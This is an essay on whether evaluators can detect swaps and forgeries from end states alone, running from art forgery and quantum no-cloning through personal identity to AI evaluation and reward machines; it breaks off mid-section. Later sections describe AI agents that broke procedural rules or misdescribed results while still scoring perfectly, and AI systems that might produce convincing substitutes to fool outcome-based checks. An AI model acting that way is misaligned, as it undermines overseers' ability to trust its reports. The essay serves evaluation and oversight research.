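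Old materials therefore defeat part of the test. Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers in the twentieth century, scraped the paint off old pictures and reused the canvases. A forger can also grind up old paint, but must still mix it with a binder, which is why Hendriks and colleagues dated the oil. Their method would not expose a forgery made with oil from the 1930s. It might also miss one made with oil from a recent harvest, because burning fossil fuels, which contain no carbon-14, has brought the level in the air back to roughly what it was before nuclear weapons tests. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment for an absolute dating* shows that laboratories can also date lead white, a common pigment, which makes forgery harder.

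The method can also mislead when nobody has cheated, because it dates the materials rather than the painting of the picture. *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas* (Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2018) notes that several years can pass between the harvest of the canvas fibres and the finished picture. Varnish and conservation work can also make the result less reliable. Excess carbon-14 in an untouched layer of paint refutes a date of 1866, but a normal level doesn't confirm it.

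### Goodman on the perfect fake

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a viewer has an aesthetic reason to care which picture is the original even when no one can spot the fake by looking. He imagines seeing Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a fake that he can't tell from it, although laboratory tests can. Not seeing a difference now doesn't prove that he never will. Knowing that the pictures differ gives him reason to think he could learn to see how, and it changes the way he looks at them now, because he is training his eye.

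Experts accepted van Meegeren's forgeries as Vermeers, but once people could compare a group of known van Meegerens with real Vermeers, even amateurs could tell them apart. An evaluator who can't distinguish a substitute from the original now may be able to after more practice.

Goodman also asked why people can forge paintings but not poems. He calls a work *autographic* if even the most exact copy doesn't count as genuine. Paintings are autographic, because only the canvas that Rembrandt painted is the *Lucretia*. Prints are autographic too, because although a print can have many genuine impressions, they must all come from the artist's plate. A poem is *allographic*, because any text with the same letters, spaces and punctuation in the same order is a genuine instance, whoever printed it. A forger can therefore fake the poet's manuscript but not the poem. A proofreader can judge whether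 a copy of a poem is genuine from its text alone, while a judge of a painting needs to know its history.

Goodman's argument about learning to see gets weaker as the fake gets better. No amount of training would help someone tell an original from an atom-for-atom replica. Goodman could reply that nobody can ever be sure of having such a replica, but this makes the original's importance depend on doubt about the copy. In "Artistic Crimes" (1979), the philosopher Denis Dutton offered a reason to value the original that doesn't depend on this doubt. He compared a forgery to a piano recording that an engineer has sped up. A listener who admires the pianist's speed is mistaken about what the pianist achieved, even if a faster pianist would have produced exactly the same sound. For Dutton, a work's history matters because it determines what somebody accomplished, even if the copy is identical down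 to the atom.

### What the no-cloning theorem forbids

In quantum mechanics, the no-cloning theorem rules out any process that could copy an object's unknown quantum state exactly onto a second object while preserving the state of the first. Physicists usually date the theorem to 1982, but *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (2017) points out that Park published a proof in 1970.

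The proof takes only a few lines. Consider a particle that can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a superposition, which is a combination of the two. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly onto a blank particle:

$$|0\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to |0\rangle|0\rangle, \qquad |1\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to |1\rangle|1\rangle$$

Quantum processes are linear, meaning that the result for a combination of states is the same combination of the separate results. Given the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine must therefore produce

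$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle\right)$$

But two copies of the superposition would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle\right)$$

These states are different. If someone measures whether each particle is 0 or 1, the machine's two particles always give the same result, whereas true copies would give different results half the time. A machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ therefore cannot copy their superposition.

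*Approximation, Proof Systems, and Correlations in a Quantum World* (2013) gives another proof that shows which states a single machine can copy. Let x be the overlap between two states, equal to 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. Copying both states would change their overlap from x to x², but quantum processes of this kind preserve overlaps, so x = x² and x must be 0 or 1. One machine can copy a whole set of states if a measurement can always tell them apart, as it can with the letters of a poem.

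*Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* treats being unable to clone an unknown quantum state as equivalent to being unable to determine it from a single object. Anyone who could determine the state could prepare more objects in it, and anyone who could make unlimited copies could measure them to determine the state. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) notes that a similar limit applies to ordinary probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias once and covers it. Copying the hidden result onto a second coin gives two coins that always agree, not two independent tosses with the same bias.

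The theorem does not stop a manufacturer who knows how to prepare a state from preparing it many times. Even for unknown states, it rules out only exact copies, and *Developments in entanglement theory and applications to relevant physical systems* (2007) describes methods that make approximate ones. An unknown state can also be transferred exactly through quantum teleportation, in which a sender and a receiver each hold one of two particles that share a joint state. The sender measures the original together with their own particle and sends the result to the receiver, who uses it to put the other particle into the original's state. The measurement destroys that state in the original, so two copies never exist at once.

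The no-cloning theorem matters little for a diamond. Its atoms are always vibrating, so even the original doesn't stay in exactly the same quantum state. Jewellers test stable features, such as which atoms sit where, and the theorem doesn't rule out copying those. The obstacle is practical, since nobody can map 10²² atoms or put that many in place. The theorem becomes useful to an evaluator if someone marks an object with a secret quantum state, as in proposals for quantum money.

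### Why electrons carry no marks

A diamond has room for flaws, but an electron doesn't. All electrons have the same mass, charge and amount of spin. Physicists describe a pair with a function ψ(a, b), where a and b stand for the position and spin direction of each electron. Exchanging the electrons changes only its sign:

$$\psi(a, b) = -\psi(b, a)$$

The probabilities of observations depend on |ψ|², which an exchange does not change. Every possible observation is therefore as likely after the exchange as before it, whatever instrument the evaluator uses.

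Experiments show that the mark does not exist, even in a hidden form. Suppose two electrons with the same spin direction collide head-on at equal speed, and a detector is placed at a right angle to their path. Either electron could reach it. If a hidden mark distinguished them, the probabilities of the two possibilities would add up, and the detector would register some electrons. Because no mark exists, the probability is instead the square of the difference between the two possibilities' quantum amplitudes. At a right angle the amplitudes are equal, so no electrons arrive.

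People can still talk about "the electron in the left-hand trap" while the traps are apart, but the phrase identifies the electron by its location. If somebody swapped the electrons in two traps and restored everything else, examining the traps would not reveal the swap. The same is true of two carbon-12 atoms in a diamond. Two stones can differ physically only in the kinds and arrangement of their atoms, not in which particular carbon-12 atoms they contain.

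### A double of a person

A double of a person would have to match the original's body, memories and behaviour. An examiner can compare the body with the original's fingerprints, dental records or DNA, if someone collected them. An identical twin would usually pass a standard DNA test but fail a fingerprint comparison. Questions about shared experiences can test memory, but the questioner must be able to verify the answers, and a double may have learned them from the original. Friends can judge speech, gait and habits, although illness or a long absence can also change these in the original.

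The French case of Martin Guerre shows how such checks can fail. In 1556 Arnaud du Tilh arrived in the village of Artigat claiming to be Guerre, who had left eight years earlier. He knew so much about Guerre's life that Guerre's wife and many neighbours accepted him for about three years. At trial, a shoemaker testified that Guerre's feet had been larger. The appeal judges in Toulouse were still leaning towards du Tilh when the real Guerre returned. According to Jean de Coras, one of the judges, Guerre at first remembered some events less well than du Tilh did, so a test of memory alone would have favoured the impostor.

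An atom-for-atom double of a person would have the same fingerprints and brain, so it would presumably pass tests of body, memory and behaviour. Whether it would be the same person depends on one's theory of identity. To find out whether a swap took place, an investigator would need evidence from outside the double, such as the original or a witness.

### Information that exists and information within reach

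If the basic laws of physics are reversible, as most physicists think, a swap in principle always leaves a difference somewhere. Under reversible laws, two different states of the whole world can never develop into the same later state. So a world in which a thief swapped the diamond an hour ago must still differ from one in which nobody did, even if the two pedestals match atom for atom.

However, the difference may be out of reach. If the vault has a skylight, some of the light that bounced off the thief escaped through it, and an hour later that light is about a billion kilometres away, where the owner can never catch up with it. The thief's body also warmed the air a little, but nobody could separate that heat from the heat of the lamps. An evaluator can use only the part of the difference that reaches its instruments, and an owner with one camera pointed at the pedestal may receive none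 of it.

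## What makes a later object the same one as before

Two people could agree about everything that happened in a vault and still disagree about whether the stone on the pedestal is the same diamond as the owner's, partly because "same" has two meanings. Objects are *qualitatively identical* if they are exactly alike, and *numerically identical* if they are one object. An atom-for-atom replica is qualitatively identical to the owner's diamond but not numerically identical to it, because there are two diamonds. One object can also change its qualities over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) points out. A pan that was cold and is now hot is still the same pan numerically.

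If a and b are numerically identical, they are one object, and by Leibniz's Law everything true of a is true of b. So if the stone on the pedestal spent yesterday in a thief's bag and the owner's diamond did not, they are two stones, however similar they look today. Identity is also transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. One object therefore can't be identical to two distinct later objects.

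Similarity is easiest for an evaluator to check, but an object can change its appearance and still be the original. In *Sticking Stages Together*, Hawley gives the example of a green tennis ball that somebody dunks in purple paint. The next day, it looks less like its former self than many other tennis balls do.

### An unbroken path

Another proposal is that the earlier and later objects must lie on one unbroken path through space and time. In *Beyond Experience*, Swartz (2001) adds that neighbouring points on the path must contain similar objects, and that every point must contain an object of the same kind. Requiring every point to contain an object exactly like the first would mean that nothing could survive a scratch. Swartz adds the same-kind requirement because, if similarity between neighbouring points were enough, a craftsman could slowly rework a paper punch into a pen, then a bracelet,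 then a scalpel, then a paper punch again, and the last punch would count as the first one.

This criterion gives the right answer about ordinary thefts and kidnappings. The diamond's path leads from the pedestal into the thief's bag, and the fake's path leads from the bag to the pedestal. A kidnapped person leaves in a van while the double walks in from the street. The broken museum bowl is a harder case because for some weeks there is a box of shards and no bowl. The restored bowl is therefore a new one by Swartz's criterion, even if every shard is back in place. Few curators would accept that. They could say the bowl went on existing in pieces, as a disassembled watch seems to do on a repairer's bench, or that it stopped existing and came back.

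Langtry (1972), in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, reports an argument by the philosopher Graham Nerlich that an object cannot vanish and later come back. Suppose an object vanishes and a similar one later appears in the same place. If the first had lasted until then, someone could have set the two side by side, so they must be different objects. This argument seems to assume its conclusion. Someone who thinks the object came back can answer that, if it had never vanished, there would have been no second object to put beside it.

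An unbroken path can also contain more than one object. Swartz imagines somebody who watches a valuable painting for five minutes, sees no change, and concludes that it is one painting throughout. But some medieval philosophers believed that God creates everything anew at each instant. If they were right, the watcher has seen a long succession of paintings. Swartz doesn't defend this belief, but uses it to show that the watcher's conclusion rests on a theory about objects as well as on observation. Hawley points out that one can trace a porridge-filled path from one side of a cauldron of porridge to the other without following any particular blob.

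### Causal continuity

Sydney Shoemaker (1979) and Armstrong, in *Identity Through Time* (1980), described cases in which the path is unbroken but the object does not survive. Shoemaker imagined one machine that makes tables vanish and another that makes tables appear. Their operators aim them at the same spot at the same instant, and the second machine produces a table exactly like the one that has just vanished. In Armstrong's version, one god annihilates a man, and another god, acting independently, happens to create a man exactly like him in the same place at that moment.

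A camera would record a table, or a man, standing there throughout, but most people judge that the first one has gone, because a causal link is missing. An ordinary table has its shape and scratches now because it had them a moment ago. A scratch made on Shoemaker's first table just before it vanished would not have appeared on the second, because the second table's features came from the settings of a machine.

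Hawley describes the missing link in terms of an object's stages, or brief phases. The state of each later stage depends on the state of the earlier ones in a way that it does not depend on the stages of other objects. Philosophers call this *immanent causation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004), some philosophers think that objects consist of such stages, much as a road consists of stretches, while others think that the whole object is present at every moment. The first group needs something like the causal link to explain which stages belong together, while the second can say that it is the same object without explaining further. On either view, an evaluator who wants evidence of sameness has reason to look for the causal link.

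Armstrong also devised a puzzle about a spinning disc, which Hawley uses to show what a series of snapshots can leave out. The disc is perfectly uniform, with no atoms or marks. Suppose somebody records everything about it at every moment, except which part at one moment continues which part at another. The record is the same whether the disc is spinning or still. Hawley concludes that the links between the disc's stages at different moments are further facts, which the stages do not determine. An opponent can deny that the spinning and still discs differ, but must then also deny that there is a fact about what a person touching the disc would have felt. Real discs have specks and flaws that reveal their motion, so in practice a film can show whether one is spinning.

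Replicas made from scans raise a difficulty that Shoemaker's machines do not. If a thief builds a replica of a diamond from a scan, the replica's features depend on the original's, so if the original had contained another flaw, the replica would too. The same is true of a museum bowl cast from a scan. Dependence alone is therefore too weak a test, and a defender of causal continuity has to add that the later object must get its features from the earlier one in the ordinary way. A diamond fairly clearly meets this condition, since its atoms keep it in shape by holding one another in place. A bowl glued together from its shards is an intermediate case, because it gets its shape partly from the shards and partly from the restorer.

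### When there are two candidates

In a 1950s article, Bernard Williams imagined that a man called Charles wakes up one day claiming to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the seventeenth-century conspirator. His claims fit everything historians can check, and his character fits too. Williams argued that memory and character are not enough to make Charles Fawkes without a continuous body, because the same thing could also happen to his brother Robert. The brothers couldn't both be Fawkes, since they would then be the same person, and nothing favours one over the other, so neither would be Fawkes. Williams thought it absurd that whether Charles is Fawkes should depend on whether Robert has the same memories, so he concluded that Charles is not Fawkes in either case.

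One objection is that bodies could divide too, as amoebas do. Williams replied that anyone who traced the history of a divided body would come across the division, whereas somebody could know all about Charles's memories and never hear of Robert. Likewise, an evaluator who traces an object's history can find a rival that a thorough examination of one candidate would miss.

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), accepted the consequence that Williams found absurd. On his *closest continuer* theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grows out of it closely enough, and more closely than anything else does. If two things tie, neither is the original. Nozick's example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose three of its twenty members reach Istanbul, go on meeting, and hear that the others are dead. They may reasonably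 think they are now the Vienna Circle. After the war they learn that nine others had been meeting in America all along, and that their own group was only an offshoot.

If a thief swaps a diamond for a replica, the stone in the thief's bag is plainly the closest continuer of the original. If the scanner had destroyed the original, the replica would have no rival, but it would still have to be close enough to count as the same diamond. Most owners would probably say that a copy made from a scan isn't. For the bowl, a reconstruction from the old shards is a closer continuer than a cast, but a museum that had lost the shards might be more willing to accept the cast as the same bowl. Nozick allows the weight given to matter, shape and history to vary with the kind of thing.

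The theory fits these judgments well, but it implies that whether a patient has survived an operation may depend on whether a different operation, in another hospital, also succeeded.

### Teletransportation and the survival of a person

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this consequence need not worry anybody, because identity isn't what matters in survival. In his best-known example, a traveller steps into a scanner on Earth and presses a button. The scanner destroys the traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button.

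In Parfit's *branch-line* case, an improved scanner leaves the original body in place, so the traveller can talk to the replica on Mars. But the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, which will fail within days. The two are different people, since one will soon die and the other will not. Yet the replica and its relation to the traveller's earlier life are just as they would have been if the scanner had destroyed the original body, as the old one did. Parfit held that the relation that matters is psychological, consisting of the overlapping memories, intentions and traits that link a person's earlier and later life. He thought that any cause could produce this relation, including a scanner. On this view, the dying traveller should regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival.

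Parfit supported this with a case in which a surgeon transplants each half of a person's brain into a separate body, and both patients wake with that person's memories and character. He thought the person would have survived if only one transplant had worked. When both work, the person can't be identical to both patients, because the patients are not identical to each other. Yet each patient has as much of what matters as a sole survivor would have had. So the person has lost identity without suffering anything as bad as death.

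Critics have raised several objections. Mark Johnston replied that identity may fail to matter in the exceptional case of division but still matter everywhere else. In a 1970 paper, Williams suggested that people care about their bodies more than such stories make it seem. If people were told that they would be tortured tomorrow, after having their memories erased and replaced with another person's, most would still dread the pain. In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson argued that each of us is a living organism and continues to exist as long as that organism is alive. On this view the scanner kills the traveller, and the replica is a new animal that wrongly remembers having been on Earth. Olson grants, however, that what people care about may not always follow identity, so he is closer to Parfit on that point than he first appears.

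Those who require a continuous body disagree about what makes it continuous. Zimmerman's *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival* addresses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's demand that, if people are wholly material and yet survive death, immanent causation must connect the dying body with some later living one. Zimmerman's "falling elevator" model is meant to meet this demand. At the moment of death, each particle of the body causes a particle to appear elsewhere while also leaving one behind in the corpse. The new living body then develops directly out of the old one, with no blueprint in between, despite the jump across space. The model shows that causal continuity and an unbroken path can each occur without the other. It also leaves two continuers, a corpse and a living body, so it seems to need a rule like Nozick's to choose between them.

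### The Ship of Theseus

Artifacts raise the same questions with less at stake. Plutarch, writing around 100 AD, reported that the Athenians preserved the ship of the hero Theseus for centuries, replacing its timbers as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. By Swartz's criterion it was, since there was a very similar ship in the harbour at every moment. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes added that if somebody had kept the old planks and reassembled them in their original order, there would be two ships, and a case for calling either one the ship of Theseus.

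The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the main theories deal with them:

| Theory | The repaired ship | The ship rebuilt from the old planks |
|---|---|---|
| A ship is distinct from the wood that makes it up | The original ship, in new wood | A different ship, in the original wood |
| Sameness is always relative to a kind of thing | The same ship as the original | The same collection of planks as the original |
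| Strictly, nothing survives a change of parts (Roderick Chisholm) | The same ship only in a loose, everyday sense | Perhaps strictly the same, if a collection of planks can survive being scattered |
| Objects have stages in time | A ship that includes the original stages | Another ship that includes the same original stages |
| Identity can be temporary | Once identical to the rebuilt ship, now distinct from it | Once identical to the repaired ship, now distinct from it |

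Each answer has a drawback. If objects have stages, for example, then two ships were in a sense in the harbour from the start, and they shared their early stages. The philosopher Justin Mooney regards the rebuilt ship as only a replica, although it contains all the original wood.

These theorists could all have a complete record of every plank and still disagree, so more observation can't settle the dispute. Conservators face a version of it too. At Ise in Japan, builders construct a new main shrine on a neighbouring plot about every twenty years, and many people regard it as the ancient shrine. A museum that rebuilt a Viking ship this way would probably have to label it a reconstruction.

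### Asking why it looks the same

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid the dispute in an appendix on narrow elicitation, their term for getting an AI system to answer questions that already make sense to a person and have a clear answer. They ask why the object looks the same as it did before, instead of whether it is the same object.

The main example is a chair at 7:05 in the evening and an apparently identical chair at 7:06. Usually the second looks like the first because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If somebody secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for a carefully matched one, that explanation is false, because the second chair looks the same only because somebody chose it to. If somebody instead replaced the whole chair during that minute, one tiny piece at a time, people might argue about whether it was still the same chair. But an AI system that said it looked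 the same because nothing had happened to it would be plainly wrong on any theory of identity.

The same question distinguishes a person from a double. People normally look as they did yesterday because they change little in a day, whereas a kidnapped person's double looks right because the kidnappers made sure of it. Christiano and colleagues observe that abnormal arrangements like this look normal only because somebody has worked to make them look that way. For example, a video played in front of a camera could show almost anything, and it shows an ordinary afternoon at home only if someone has arranged it. Christiano and colleagues don't require the system to describe the kidnapping, which might involve technology that the owner could not understand. They would even accept "the resemblance arose by chance" as an answer, as long as the system did not give the ordinary explanation.

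Christiano and colleagues' third example is an AI system that makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. They don't expect a clear answer to whether it is really a strawberry, since nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. Instead, they suggest asking "why" repeatedly. An ordinary strawberry is there because somebody picked it from a plant. If the AI might have made the plant too, one can ask why the plant is as it is, and the ordinary answer is that it grew from the seed of an earlier plant. Going back far enough leads to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. If the AI made the fruit, a plant or a seed, the ordinary explanation fails at that step. An owner could trace a diamond back in the same way to the day it went into the vault.

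The question is a practical version of causal continuity. It rules out Shoemaker's second table, which matches the first because of a machine's settings, and the thief's replica, which matches because of a scan. It also avoids the problem with transitivity, because there can be a true explanation of why each of two ships looks like Theseus's ship.

The question less clearly settles cases of gradual replacement. Christiano and colleagues say that Theseus's ship looks the same after many years because people who replace planks tend to choose similar ones. That explanation is true, and it distinguishes the ship from one that nobody has touched. But an outcome evaluator has to score the result, and the explanation doesn't determine whether an owner who asked for the ship to be preserved should be satisfied.

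Honest repair is a harder test, because a restorer and a forger both work to make something look as it did before. An evaluator that accepted only unaltered objects would penalise a museum for mending its bowl. Christiano and colleagues list, among their deceptions, a person with some neurons controlled by tiny computers. But some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes in the brain that reduce their tremor, and they move normally partly because of a device. Their treatment is benign because they agreed to it and it does what they want, and an evaluator could not learn either fact from the mechanism alone.

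Somebody therefore has to decide which causes count as normal. Christiano and colleagues use the standard of the person asking, who has a simple story in mind about how things came to look as they do. But these stories differ between people. A curator who ordered a restoration expects glue to be part of the story, and a visitor may not. For the electrodes, the patient's view should presumably count for more than an observer's. An evaluator could reduce the problem by listing in advance which kinds of intervention are permitted and who can approve others. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set borderline cases aside, because they think something has already gone wrong if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and well. This reasoning is persuasive for kidnapping but less so for hospitals and museums, where people intervene every day.

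Asking why also reveals only causes that the person asking can understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who picks a ten-second advertisement that will lead one viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Each step between the advertisement and the decision looks like ordinary life, so asking why would reveal nothing wrong. They suggest checking such cases separately by asking how the viewer would have turned out after seeing other, equally ordinary advertisements. If almost all of those possible versions of the viewer would have been dismayed by the paperclips, the actual viewer's enthusiasm is suspect. They regard this idea as unfinished. It is also hard to get a true answer to the "why" question, since *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an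 honest agent.

### What an evaluator would have to examine

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the theory. If sameness requires an unbroken path or an ordinary causal link, the evaluator needs evidence about past events. Even a poor recording of the hour when a swap could have happened would then be more useful than any examination of a perfect replica.

On Nozick's theory, even a complete history of the stone might not establish whether it is the original, because that can depend on whether a rival continuer exists somewhere else. The evaluator would have to search for other continuers, and could be confident there were none only by knowing what had happened to the original. In the vault, that means tracking whatever left the building as well as whatever stayed on the pedestal.

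Parfit's view seems to make the evaluator's task much easier. If a double has all of a person's memories and traits because somebody copied them, it has what matters in survival, and an evaluator who examined it would find nothing important missing. But a good result would not show that everyone was safe. In a branch-line case the original may still be alive in the kidnappers' cellar, and that person's suffering matters as much as the double's on Parfit's view too.

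## Whether the end state can reveal continuity without access to the process

If sameness requires an unbroken path or an ordinary causal link, then whether the stone on the pedestal is the owner's diamond depends on what happened to it earlier. This suggests an argument that an evaluator who examines only the end state can't settle the matter:

1. Whether an object is the original is a fact about its history.
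2. A history with a swap and a history without one can produce the same observed end state.
3. An evaluator's verdict depends only on what it observes.
4. So an evaluator that observes only the end state gives both histories the same verdict, and is wrong about one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Each of the three has exceptions.

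### Whether sameness depends on history

Examining the end state would be enough if the owner counted any stone with the right composition as the diamond, since a perfect replica would then be the original. That standard is sensible for apricots, but it implies that an owner loses nothing when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect replica.

If the owner instead identifies the diamond with its particular atoms, the claim that this is the same diamond is still a claim about history. The atoms are in the stone now, but carbon-12 atoms carry no marks that would show they were on the pedestal yesterday.

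### Different histories with the same end state

The second premise requires only that a matching pair of histories can occur. For an owner with one camera, a piece of cut glass is enough to produce such a pair. A jeweller or a laboratory can detect many swaps by finding traces of the substitute's past. To refute the premise, though, an evaluator would have to detect every kind of swap that somebody might carry out, including those nobody has tried yet.

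Matching end states are common when AI agents carry out tasks with software tools. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on a test of the final database and the agent's final message. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one procedural rule. Many violations were minor, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. In others, the agent skipped a required calculator and did the sum itself. When the sum was right, the final database was the same as if the agent had followed the rule.

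*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found that grading only the final reply overstated four systems' success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, compared with also checking the agents' actions and the resulting state of the software. Some of the gap may therefore come from replies that misdescribed the end state, and checking that state would have exposed them.

### Records that form part of the end state

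Suppose the vault's door has a mechanical counter that goes up by one each time the door opens. An hour after a theft, the counter is as much a part of the end state as the stone. An owner who reads it learns something about the past hour without having watched it.

A thief can match the stone with a good replica, but to match the whole building, the thief must also leave no trace of the swap in the counter, the log on the vault's computer or the guard's memory.

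Information about the process can reach an evaluator in two ways. With *direct* process access, the evaluator receives readings while the events happen, as an owner does by watching a live camera. With *stored* process access, the evaluator later reads a record made during the events. An evaluator who examines only the end state can still have stored access if the record has survived.

In practice, live readings and stored records differ in when someone can tamper with them. A thief must falsify a live reading during the theft, but can alter a stored record at any time until the owner reads it. Seals and custody chains exist partly to make such alterations harder. Live viewing still depends on some storage, because an owner who watches at noon and gives a verdict at six relies on memory, though the thief probably can't edit that memory.

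### What background knowledge can do

An evaluator's verdict also depends on its prior beliefs. These can't help it tell apart two histories that look the same, since it brings the same beliefs to both, but they can make its verdicts very reliable.

Suppose thieves attempt a swap in one vault in 10,000, and a thief has one chance in 1,000 of finding a stone that matches the owner's photographs. If the stone on the pedestal matches, the probability that it is a substitute is about one in ten million, so the owner does not need to watch the vault.

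This confidence depends on matching stones being hard to find. If a machine can make one to order, every swap leaves a match, and the probability that the stone was swapped rises to one in 10,000, the same as if the owner had never looked. It will probably rise further, since a cheap substitute gives thieves more reason to try. An AI system that searches for high-scoring plans could raise both the chance that a swap leaves a match and the chance that a swap happens, because it might be able to make good substitutes and would have no reason to reject plans that use them.

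Nozick's account of knowledge helps explain what the owner loses. He argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The owner meets this condition while matching stones are rare, because a thief would almost certainly have left a poor match and the owner would have noticed. The owner no longer meets it once perfect matches are cheap, even if nobody has touched the diamond.

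### Rewards that depend on history

Engineers face a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Standard methods assume that each reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward for keeping the original diamond on the pedestal is not Markovian if the state includes only what is on the pedestal now.

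The usual solution is to add memory to the state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a small device that runs alongside the environment, changes its own state when certain events occur, and determines the reward. In the paper's example, a robot should bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Its position on arrival is the same whether or not it has coffee, so the reward machine starts in one state and moves to another when the robot collects the coffee. The robot gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the office while the machine is in the second state. If it steps on a decoration, the task ends without a reward.

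A simple reward machine has a finite set of states U, a starting state, possibly some terminal states F, and two functions. If 𝒫 is the set of events it responds to, the functions are

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

2^𝒫 is the set of all combinations of events that might occur at one moment. Given the machine's state and the current combination, δ_u determines the next state and δ_r determines the reward. A separate labelling function identifies which events have occurred.

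For the diamond, two states are enough. The machine starts in the state "kept" and responds to each camera picture like this:

| Machine state | Stone in the picture | Stone missing from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Stays in "kept"; reward of 1 if this is the final picture | Moves to "lost"; no reward |
| Lost | Stays in "lost"; no reward | Stays in "lost"; no reward |

Suppose the camera takes four pictures. In one history, the stone is in all of them. In another, it is missing from the third and a stone is back in the fourth. The final pictures are identical, but the machine ends in "kept" and gives 1 in the first case, and ends in "lost" and gives 0 in the second. The reward is therefore a function of the final picture and the machine's state together, not of the picture alone. In general, if S is the set of environment states and U is the set of machine states, a reward that is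 not Markovian over S can be Markovian over S × U. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine supplies just enough memory to make the reward Markovian.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. It can enforce a rule that the door may open at most three times, but if there is no limit on the number of stones, it can't check that as many came back as went out.

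A more serious problem for the diamond is that the machine stores whether the stone left view, not whether somebody swapped it. If a cleaner's cloth covers the stone in one picture, the reward is lost even though the diamond is safe. If a thief swaps the diamond between two pictures, the machine stays in the "kept" state.

Memory that serves one purpose may also lack a fact needed for another. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must reach two places without ever touching lava. The agent's compressed memory may work well for many tasks but no longer record whether the agent touched lava.

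In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) study computer games in which a player sees a coloured grid but not everything that affects what happens next. In one game, the view scrolls, so two positions can show the same grid although moving right has a different effect in each. They prove that a memory sufficient to predict the results of any future actions must distinguish every two histories after which some sequence of actions would have different results. The current grid is therefore not enough when two such histories end in the same grid.

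A memory that supports perfect predictions need not record differences that no future action could reveal. If a replica would always give the system the same observations as the original, the memory can omit the swap. For the memory to include it, someone has to decide that the swap matters and arrange to store it.

### Reward models with and without memory

The same limitation applies to reward models that score pictures. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a robot's progress from two camera images and a description of the task. The model gives identical images the same reward even if the true states differ, but the researchers note that an image-based reward can still be theoretically sound if the model has a memory or observes the whole trajectory. The reward then depends on a *belief state*, a probability distribution over possible true states.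 In their simulated tasks the cameras usually covered the whole scene, so the problem was mostly theoretical. In the vault, memory would help only if the swap had changed at least one picture.

Parac and Ardon (2026) measured the effect of memory directly in *RM-VLM*. They gave a vision-language model, which processes images and text, the frames of a simple grid game in random order. The player had to reach a triangle and then a circle, and the model had to estimate the player's progress in each frame. The correlation between its estimates and the true order of the frames was 0.54. When the game coloured objects yellow after the player visited them, the correlation rose to 0.88. When the researchers used the model's labels to find the moment the player reached the triangle, and estimated progress separately before and after it, the correlation was 0.99.

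The yellow colour is a stored record of the history, visible in a single frame, while splitting the game at the triangle requires access to the sequence of events. Both worked much better than the bare frames, but the yellow version required a game designed to leave marks.

A reward machine's memory also preserves labeling errors. The researchers randomly flipped 2% of the labels in their grid games and used a reward machine that treated every label as correct. The share of successful runs fell to 0.55 on one task and 0.70 on another. The diamond machine would be especially vulnerable, because a single false "missing" moves it to "lost" permanently. If each picture of a safe diamond had an independent 2% chance of being labeled "missing", the machine would still be in "kept" after a hundred pictures only about 13% of the time.

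Parac and Ardon therefore keep a probability for each state of the machine and update it using the known error rates. This raised the two figures to 0.79 and 0.85. Suppose the diamond's labels are right 98% of the time and the diamond is removed at one picture in 1,000. A single "missing" label then raises the probability that it is gone to only about 5%, so an evaluator could wait for more evidence before drawing a conclusion.

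### When sensors can reveal a hidden event

Control engineers studied hidden events in machinery in the 1990s. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) describes how companies wanted to find faults in car exhaust systems and in heating and ventilation. These systems had few sensors, and a valve could stick without any sensor registering it directly. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues gave an exact condition for when an engineer can infer such a fault from the other readings.

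They describe a system by the sequences of events, or runs, that can occur in it. Some events are observable and others are hidden. A *projection* P erases the hidden ones, so that

$$P(\text{open, swap, close}) = \text{open, close}$$

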